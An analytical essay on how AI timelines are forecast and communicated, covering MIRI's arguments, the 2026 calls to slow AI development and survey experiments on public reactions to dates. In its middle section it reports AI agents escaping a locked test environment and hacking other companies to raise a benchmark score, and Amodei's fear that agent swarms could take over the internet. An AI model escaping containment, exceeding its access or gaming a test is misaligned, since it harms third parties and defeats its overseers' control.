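Forecasters still disagreed in the middle of 2026, when the median dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and from Metaculus were about eighteen years apart, though different definitions may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's mathematical results in September may have changed some minds, but they are the kind of sign that Yudkowsky expected people to argue about. People can take them as evidence that AI is becoming generally intelligent or conclude that mathematics was easier to automate than it looked, as many did with chess after 1997.

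His prediction that there would be no unmistakable sign "that everyone knows and agrees on" is hard to refute, however, because people rarely all agree on anything. Governments can pass laws without unanimity, so a sign that convinced two-thirds of legislators might be enough. The essay would be more useful if it had said how much agreement would count as an alarm.

Some of the essay's more specific expectations were wrong. Yudkowsky thought that an AI impressive enough in conversation to alarm the sceptics would already be an AGI, but ChatGPT impressed millions of people without being one by most definitions. He also expected prestigious heads of AI groups to keep dismissing the fear of extinction until the very end. Instead, several company heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and employees of AI companies signed their own public letter in 2026. Yudkowsky used "alarm" to mean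 something that makes it socially safe to show fear. Many people in the industry now feel able to show it, although they still disagree about the date.

Yudkowsky doubted that even a clear sign would help much. He argued that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords won't become competent after the first large theft. He calls this "the law of continued failure", but it is closer to a rule of thumb. The Y2K repairs are a partial counterexample, since governments and companies ignored the fault for decades but still fixed it in time, helped by a deadline that nobody disputed.

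### Sure of the outcome and vague about the year

In 2024 MIRI prioritised policy and communications over research. Its stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide (MIRI, 2024). Advisers had told it to be diplomatic and save its credibility, but it chose to be blunt, which it described as "simply telling the truth as we know it". It said that many other organisations were already softening the message while their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences were tired of political manoeuvring, and that a mild message would never win support for so drastic a measure. It accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

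The strategy included plans for a short book, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, and "it" means superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, would change the title only by adding "probably" before "dies". MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to its views published the same year, puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

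The book's website says that there are "easy calls and hard calls", and that the date is a hard one. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he had no way of knowing that the first would be ready in six years. Someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing its date, as an engineer may know that a corroding bridge will collapse if nobody repairs it, but not which winter. Leaving out the date does not make the outcome of superintelligence an easy call, though, because nobody has seen one, whereas engineers have seen many bridges collapse. Some reviewers think the outcome is still open, including Kraus (2025) in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

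To show how unreliable dates are, the book's website notes that the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. But in July 2026 the median on what appears to be the same question was October 2032, which is little changed from three years earlier. A steady forecast can still be wrong, but this one no longer seems to shift with every new model, so it supports the website's case less well than it did in 2023.

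MIRI does give a rough timeline. Its page on the subject says there is no sophisticated method for calculating a year, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's rejection of biological anchors. MIRI says it would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be if it were still more than twenty years away. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need at most two more innovations as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

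If "surprised" means that MIRI gives the later dates a chance of 20% or less, then it gives superintelligence at least an 80% chance of arriving by about 2045. The forecasting panel's experts gave AGI, which is easier to achieve, only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. MIRI is therefore making a much stronger claim about timing than "nobody knows" suggests, though most people who read the book's title will never learn that MIRI has a view on timing.

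### What a missing date costs

One year without superintelligence can't refute MIRI's view, but it should count slightly against it. Suppose MIRI's view is that superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and a sceptic says 1%. After one year without it, the odds on MIRI's view relative to the sceptic's fall by 4%. After ten, they have fallen by about a third. A listener needs a number from MIRI to do this calculation, and without one MIRI faces no consequence for being wrong until the 2040s.

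Yudkowsky has been wrong about a date before. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* finds dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, and concludes that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. Declining to give a year might be a sensible response to the first mistake, or a way to avoid putting another one on the record. Shariatmadari adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve him.

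People who have to divide up money or staff need some estimate of the date. Yudkowsky himself once gave a median of about 2035, when the researcher Carl Shulman's was about 2080. He then considered deleting both dates and saying only that their estimates were 45 years apart, because he thought trying to time the event was "a huge distraction". Someone reminded him that his date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and a sister organisation that taught people to reason better.

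The date matters even for a shutdown. If superintelligence is two years away, governments have to stop its development now, but if it is twenty years away, they could allow fifteen more years of useful products and then stop. MIRI's policy therefore depends on its fire-alarm argument, that nobody would recognise the fifteenth year when it came. But that argument creates a difficulty for MIRI's more modest request, that governments prepare an "off-switch" in case they decide to halt AI later. If no sign will ever persuade governments that the time has come, it is unclear what would make them use the switch.

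Readers also tend to supply their own date. A demand to stop immediately implies that the danger is close, and at least one critic has inferred a date from Yudkowsky's bets and remarks. If nothing has happened by 2035, many people will probably feel that he was wrong, even though he declined to name a date.

Alexander, in *Book Review*, compares MIRI with advocates who prefer a moderate tone so that universities, companies and governments will keep listening. He observes that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is better public relations. Neither has much evidence for the claim about public relations. MIRI admitted in its strategy that the effect of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews was hard to measure.

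### Whether to say that AGI may be far away

A related argument began on a forum for people worried about AI, after somebody asked how to communicate the reasons AGI might not be near. The person was concerned about the harm to the community if it believed AGI was closer than it is. One reply was that the public can take in only a simple message. If advocates say AGI is "probably near", people will drop the "probably", and it is better for them to hear "near" than "not near". On this view, it is more important to communicate even a modest chance that AGI is near than the chance that it is not.

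Another participant agreed that much of the public would drop the qualifier, but thought the most important people to convince were those who could tell the difference. Those people, the participant argued, would see an advocate who pretends to know the date as a fraud. The participant preferred saying "we think there's a substantial probability" of AGI within ten years, and choosing words that would still be roughly true after careless listeners simplified them.

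They had been discussing different audiences. The first replier admitted to having missed that the question was about how people who work on AI safety should talk to each other. The case for stressing the near date is much weaker within that group. Suppose there are four good arguments that AGI is near and four equally good arguments that it is far, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all eight should finish where she started. If her colleagues mention only the first four, she will end up at about 5 to 1 in favour of a near date, and she will choose her research and career accordingly. Cotra had noticed a similar imbalance in the criticism of her own dates.

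Being open about uncertainty is also the better public policy for an advocate who wants to keep people's trust for more than a few years. If she says "near" when she means a 30% chance, she will seem to have been wrong 70% of the time. The strongest objection is that officials may treat any admitted doubt as permission to wait. But she can respond by explaining why a 30% chance is already enough to justify preparing, which is also what she believes.

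Advocates have also held back evidence for early dates. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) invited people to dispute his account of how Open Philanthropy and others had judged AI timelines. One respondent recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The respondent said the speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential, because they feared outsiders would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If that account is right, people who relied on the public debate in 2018 saw later dates than some insiders were considering.

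MIRI is fairly candid in its longer writing. Its page on timing says that language models could "hit a wall", that self-driving cars took surprisingly long to perfect, and that earlier periods of excitement about AI ended in slowdowns.

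## The 2026 calls to slow down: urgency with an uncertain date

In the summer and autumn of 2026, many of the people who build the most advanced AI asked for ways to slow it down. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, several researchers gave warnings, and 22 academics and company scientists published a joint paper. They argued from trends in AI research, a security incident and how long it takes to prepare. None of them based their case on a single year, which *AI 2027* had appeared to do.

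The appeals all came after a security incident at OpenAI. On 21 July the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

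### A request for brakes

The employees published their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", a week after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including Dario Amodei. The signatories wrote that it was "hard to predict exactly" how much automating AI research would speed up progress, but that there was "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

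People who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 could both sign this letter, provided they think that governments may need the tools and that building them will take years. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and was even vaguer about timing. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduces, it said the world may need to slow AI down "at some point in the future".

The letter's signatories did not say, however, what rate of progress or what kind of accident should lead a government to use the tools. MIRI's proposed off-switch also lacks such a trigger.

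Some of the press reported a request for tools to slow AI down as a request to slow it down, though asking for the tools doesn't imply that a slowdown is already needed. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) did this in its headline, but the article quoted the actual request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept the condition, explaining that the tools were for slowing AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

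### Near dangers without a deadline

By September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). He put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. His warning is therefore better evidence than the same words from someone who has been alarmed for twenty years. But "very near term" could mean six months or three years, and "meaningful"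 could mean 2% or 40%, so listeners can't tell how far his view had shifted, and nobody will be able to score the warning later.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

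That puts the danger between March and September 2027. But Amodei was expressing a worry about what AI might be capable of by then. If no such botnet has appeared by late 2027, he may have been wrong about the capability, or developers may have prevented the attack by doing what he asked. It will be hard to tell which, as it was with the Y2K bug.

His other figure, "an extra year or two", is a length of delay rather than a forecast. He wrote that having this extra time before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to make AI follow human intentions more reliably. How much they would have to slow down to gain it depends on how much time they have left. The table shows the average pace of progress, as a share of today's, that would gain the extra time.

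| Time left at today's pace | Pace that gains one year | Pace that gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 2 years | 67% | 50% |
| 4 years | 80% | 67% |
| 10 years | 91% | 83% |

If AI is ten years from the critical level, developers could delay reaching it by a year with a slowdown that few customers would notice, but if it is one year away, they would have to halve their pace immediately. In January Amodei had written that powerful AI might be only one to two years away. If the critical level is equally close, he was asking for AI progress to slow to between a third and two-thirds of its current speed, which is more drastic than "pacing" suggests.

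Amodei also explained why he wanted the time now, though he had seen little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This argument for slowing down in 2026 doesn't depend on knowing when the danger will arrive, though it does assume that the danger isn't already here.

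He asked AI companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access.

### A tentative 2028

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, gave the most explicit date. It reports that "some tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The paper discusses the possibility that AI will speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

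A simple extrapolation shows why "tentative" is the right word. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. A project that takes a person two months is about 330 working hours, nearly seven doublings away. The horizon will reach that length in August 2028 if it doubles every four months, or in the spring of 2030 if it doubles every seven months, as it did over the longer run. Both dates assume that real research projects resemble the software tasks in METR's tests.

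Chan and colleagues are less cautious in their abstract, where they say AI is "on track" to take over most, and perhaps all, of the work of AI research within a few years. The summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website is more cautious than the abstract and attributes the prospect of full automation within a few years to "some experts". A journalist could accurately quote any of these versions.

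Whether automating research would cause an explosion depends on r, the returns to research effort. In the usual model, each time the total amount of research doubles, AI software becomes 2^r times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2^r times as many automated researchers. If r is 1.2, the workforce grows 2.3-fold. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but the larger workforce finishes it in 87% of the time the last one took. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so progress slows instead of exploding.

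Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. Shortages of computing power or data could slow it, as could tasks that are hard to automate and training runs that can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on these obstacles as preliminary and mixed.

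### Arguing from the time it takes to prepare

Most of Chan and colleagues' recommendations don't depend on the 2028 date. They argue that governments have to prepare before they know whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because it would outpace normal policymaking and because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

Suppose it takes three years to negotiate a treaty and build the means of checking that countries obey it. A forecaster gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance of starting by the end of 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040. If governments want the treaty ready by the end of 2029, they have to begin by the end of 2026. That deadline stays the same if the forecaster later moves her median to 2050 but still gives a 10% chance by the end of 2029. An advocate who argues this way also loses little credibility if no intelligence explosion has started by then,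 because she said it probably wouldn't.

The argument still needs a rough probability, or it would justify preparing for every conceivable disaster. It also needs an estimate of how long each measure takes, and Chan and colleagues offer little beyond "years". The argument is better for preparing than for slowing down. It supports standard reports from AI companies on how much of their research is automated, emergency plans, and tools for checking international agreements. Amodei's request to slow down immediately also requires either a danger that is close or a reason why time is especially valuable now, and he offers both.

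### The paper and its headlines

The paper ends with the sentence "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Stan (2026) used only the second half as a headline, *The window for action may close*. Olson (2026) changed the condition from an intelligence explosion to AI improving itself, in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a reader could easily conclude that AI has begun improving itself and that the window is closing now. Chan and colleagues say the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion.

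Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) told Chinese readers that a year of AI progress might shrink to five weeks and that the explosion was closer than people imagined. The headline omitted the conditions behind the five-week figure. Even if AI research were fully automated by mid-2028, an assumption that goes beyond the tentative extrapolation, progress would reach that speed only around the end of 2029.

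The Brazilian report *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (Exame, 2026) warned in its headline that the pace of AI might become uncontrollable in the coming years. Chan and colleagues had given a date for the automation of research, but the headline applied it to the loss of control that might follow. The article itself was more careful, giving the mid-2028 projection and listing several obstacles.

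A news story can keep a paper's hedges. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* told Spanish-speaking readers that the evidence was preliminary and partly indirect, and that the paper did not present an explosion as inevitable. In these few articles, the headlines left out more of the uncertainty than the text did, but the sample is too small to show how common each kind of coverage was.

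### Whether the measurements justify the alarm

Sceptics say the alarm goes beyond the evidence. In *Where's the ‘intelligence explosion’?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that models with good benchmark scores don't always make people more productive.

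Their most striking figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Diario TI points out that the company's observations don't independently confirm the paper's hypotheses, and that Anthropic itself distinguishes between running an experiment people have defined and deciding which questions are worth pursuing.

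Even at face value, 26% is a modest gain. If AI takes over 26% of researchers' work and they spend the saved time on the rest, they work about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% they would work twice as fast, at 90% ten times and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the acceleration comes at the end. The small speedup so far, which sceptics can fairly point to, is also what one would expect shortly before a large one. The measurements fit both a coming explosion and a long wait before AI can do the last few tasks, and Chan and colleagues ask for mandatory reporting partly to find out which is right.

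In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) questions the mathematics of the most extreme forecasts. He argues that runaway growth, in which progress approaches infinity by a fixed date, is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the "generation time", the time for one cycle of the feedback loop, to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose the first generation of AI takes three months to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the last. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into six months. If every generation needs a three-month training run, only two generations would fit. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, which might still be too fast for governments to manage.

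Other critics doubted the motives. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists a marketing ploy as one reading of the essay, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Gary Marcus had already complained that warnings of imminent AGI give AI companies free publicity. A coordinated slowdown would also hurt the leading companies less than stopping alone, and Amodei promised that it would not sacrifice their commercial advantage. However, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for coordination, because it would otherwise lose customers to a faster rival, so asking for coordination is weak evidence of either motive.

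The letter, the essay and the paper are also not independent warnings, because some of the same people and evidence are behind more than one of them. Amodei, Clark and Pachocki all signed the July letter, and Clark and Pachocki then helped write the September paper, which draws on figures from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Rivals agree and the president refuses

Altman said he agreed with Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk backed the essay, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote that "the direction is correct".

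The incidents could explain all of these reactions, so it would be a mistake to credit them to Amodei's wording. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", and he had talked publicly about slowing down after the July breach. State politicians had also acted before Amodei did. On 4 September, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), from lawmakers behind three state AI laws, described the recent behaviour of AI models as a "warning shot" and urged companies to coordinate the pace of development. Appeals that named a year might have worked just as well that summer, or better.

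Donald Trump refused. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Associated Press reported in late September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. Softer wording about dates would not have answered that objection, because an early date is a reason to hurry for someone who thinks the first country to build powerful AI wins. Chinese critics were suspicious too, and according to Alberto, the newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

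On 29 September, the day after the paper on intelligence explosions appeared, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He outlined a law that would require them and set "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. He still thought pausing AI was neither feasible nor desirable, but he described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and called for AI companies to slow down enough to get through it safely.

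In his 2 December commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. But he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate", and that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risk very small.

The AI Futures Project had gone back to naming a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November forecast, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

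## Telling the public 2026, 2030 or 2060: an experiment

In March 2024 two political scientists, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University, tested whether the public responds differently to near and distant AI timelines. They gave Americans different dates for the arrival of AI that could take people's jobs. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), their paper in *The Journal of Politics*, reports that nearer dates generally didn't make people more concerned than distant ones, or more supportive of policies to help. People who argue about whether a warning should name a year usually assume that the year affects the public. Advocates hope an early date will make people act, and critics worry that it will frighten them needlessly.

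### Three dates and a control group

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. One version dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, another to 2030 and the third to 2060. The fourth group, the control, received no information about timing.

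Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and gave their views on several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining, and a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone).

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. Someone who plans to move house in two years thinks about a bigger garden, but a week before the move she thinks about boxes and the van. Similarly, a worker who reads that AI will take jobs in 2060 might think vaguely about the future of work, while one who reads 2026 might think about her manager and her mortgage. The nearer date should therefore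 cause more alarm, and perhaps more demand for government help.

### A small rise in worry, and no change on policy

The nearer dates did not generally increase concern about job loss, or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, these participants were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group but had the same views on policy.

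UC Merced's news release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the most distant of the three dates, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss.

The simplest reading of this result is that any of the texts made people slightly more worried, whatever its date. The result doesn't establish that distant dates worry people more than near ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). If the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.08, only the first effect would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. With three dates to test, there was also a chance of up to 14% that at least one would look significant even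 if none had any effect.

The news release is confusing on this point. Near the top, it says that shorter timelines made respondents "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs, which seems to conflict with the result for 2060 further down. A reader who stopped early would think roughly the opposite of what the abstract reports.

The experiment also resembles a test of anchoring, because it gave random groups of people dates up to 34 years apart and then asked them for their own estimates. With an anchoring index of 0.4, the 2026 and 2060 groups' estimates would have differed by about 14 years. But according to the release, the texts did not meaningfully change people's views on when job losses would occur, though some respondents predicted automation "somewhat sooner".

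One short text was not enough to make the public adopt an expert's date. The anchor may have been weak because nobody first asked participants to compare their own estimate with it, as Tversky and Kahneman did. People may also resist a date that comes as part of a claim they reject, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune isn't part of any claim.

### Whether 2060 was more believable

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 prediction may have caused more worry because it was more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This could happen even if people dread an early loss more. If a reader thinks the 2026 prediction has a 5% chance of being right and the 2060 prediction a 50% chance, she would have to find the earlier loss ten times as bad for the two predictions to worry her equally.

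People's date estimates were hard to shift, which fits this explanation, since those who disbelieved the early dates would have had no reason to revise their own. Construal level theory could accommodate it too, because unlikely events also feel distant. But if a near date can increase alarm by feeling close or reduce it by sounding unlikely, the theory would be compatible with almost any result unless researchers measured both how close the date felt and how likely it seemed.

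There are other reasons to doubt the credibility explanation. Anyone older than about 31 in March 2024 will be at least 67 by the end of 2060, so most American adults had little reason to fear for their own jobs that far ahead. They may have been thinking of their children, or of workers in general. The 2030 date should have been more believable than 2026, but it did not significantly raise worry either.

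Menon and Zhang acknowledge that the study did not measure whether participants believed the forecasts. A follow-up could ask a separate group to rate how believable each text was, since asking the main participants could make them suspicious. It could also keep the date at 2030 and change only the source, naming a panel with a good forecasting record in one version and a company that sells AI in another. If credibility matters, the panel's forecast should cause more worry than the company's.

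Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment with dates. The closest precedent is Zhang's earlier work. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experiments in which she made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation. Those experiments make the policy result more credible, but they don't show whether the date matters.

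American opinion has also changed since March 2024. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reported that the average worker saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. A prediction of mass job loss two years ahead might therefore sound less outlandish today than in 2024. It might also have less effect, because many of the people it could alarm are already worried.

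### What people expect without being told a date

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of the Swedish public that did not suggest a year to respondents. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 randomly sampled adults took part, a response rate of 25%. For each of six developments, respondents first said whether AI would lead to it, and those who said yes then chose a period. The table shows four of the six developments.

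| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| AI does all jobs as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

The "never" column probably overstates people's confidence. Someone who saw a 40% chance that AI would one day do every job had to choose between "will" and "will not", and would presumably have chosen "will not". As Fors Connolly and colleagues point out, the question was also worded much like the one about occupations that led AI researchers to give much later dates.

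The public's answers were not entirely consistent either. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI to match people at every job, even though a machine that could outwit humanity should also be able to do ordinary jobs such as accounting. Some respondents may have thought that jobs such as nursing need a human, however clever the machine.

If Americans in 2024 shared the views of these Swedes, most of Menon and Zhang's participants read a date for something they did not expect to happen. An advocate who tells such people 2030 instead of 2060 is arguing about when it will happen before they accept that it could. A forecaster who already expects AGI in 2045 would have much more reason to care about the difference between the two dates.

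### Political arguments and vivid examples

Other kinds of message have changed people's views on policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Participants read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one described lost jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced one said the future was uncertain, described possible gains and losses, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers.

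In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects on support for particular policies were less consistent. For example, all three statements slightly increased support for redistribution, including the optimistic one, which predicted prosperity.

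These results seem to conflict with Menon and Zhang's experiment, which found no effect on policy views, but sample size may partly explain the difference. If they had asked the same yes-or-no question, they would have missed a true effect of 4 points about seven times in ten with groups of 610. Their experiment is good evidence that a date has no large effect on policy views, but it does not rule out a small one. The messages also differed. Battiston and colleagues gave people a political argument that proposed a remedy, whereas Menon and Zhang gave them an expert prediction without saying what the government should do about it.

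The balanced statement increased demand for intervention even though it admitted uncertainty. However, people who read either the balanced or the optimistic statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The uncertainty or the good news that came with it may have discouraged them, but the experiment can't separate the two. Willingness was also a poor guide to action, since nearly 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org but only about 3% did. Among those who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one.

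Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues that made the threat more personal. Workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task in their occupation. This affected their support for restrictions such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Workers can judge such a video without having to trust an expert, as they must with a predicted date.

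A date may be a weak way of making a danger feel near. In two experiments, *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine personalised episodes about long-term risks. Participants felt closer to the risks than people who had read an expert's text, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Construal level theory may therefore be right that closeness matters, even though changing "2060" to "2026" does little to make a risk feel closer. But Menon and Zhang cite a wider literature in which feeling close to a risk often doesn't lead people to support a policy.

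### Ranges and vague caveats

Menon and Zhang's texts each gave a single year. An honest forecaster would want to give a range, but many communicators fear that doing so will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this happens, using facts such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some participants saw only an estimate of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

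Across four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. It also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the number, while the range had no measurable effect on that trust. In a further experiment on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers each saw one of three versions of an article about unemployment. Readers found the 3.9% unemployment rate less certain when the article included a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, but they trusted it just as much.

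Adding only a small hedge, such as "estimated" or "around", did not make readers think a number was less certain. This supports the advocates who expect the public to drop the "probably" from "AGI is probably near". When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range without explaining it, readers did not see the number as more uncertain either. A reader might likewise see little difference between a forecast of AGI in "2035 to 2045" and one of "2028 to 2070".

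Unemployment statistics describe the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,309 British adults in May 2020. Some read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or the people who made it. A vague caveat again lowered trust in the forecast, though not in its source.

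However, Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw one figure. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An advocate with hostile listeners may hear mostly from the second group.

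Words for probability cause a different problem, because people disagree about what they mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Studies by David Budescu and colleagues found that readers typically took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the numbers beside the words narrowed the gap. Unlike the panel, Paul Christiano gave no definition for his phrase "meaningful risk".

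### A range for something that happens once

The advice to replace a vague caveat with numbers probably applies to AI timelines. "A 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045" is more informative than "timelines are very uncertain", and these experiments give some reason to expect that it would reduce trust less.

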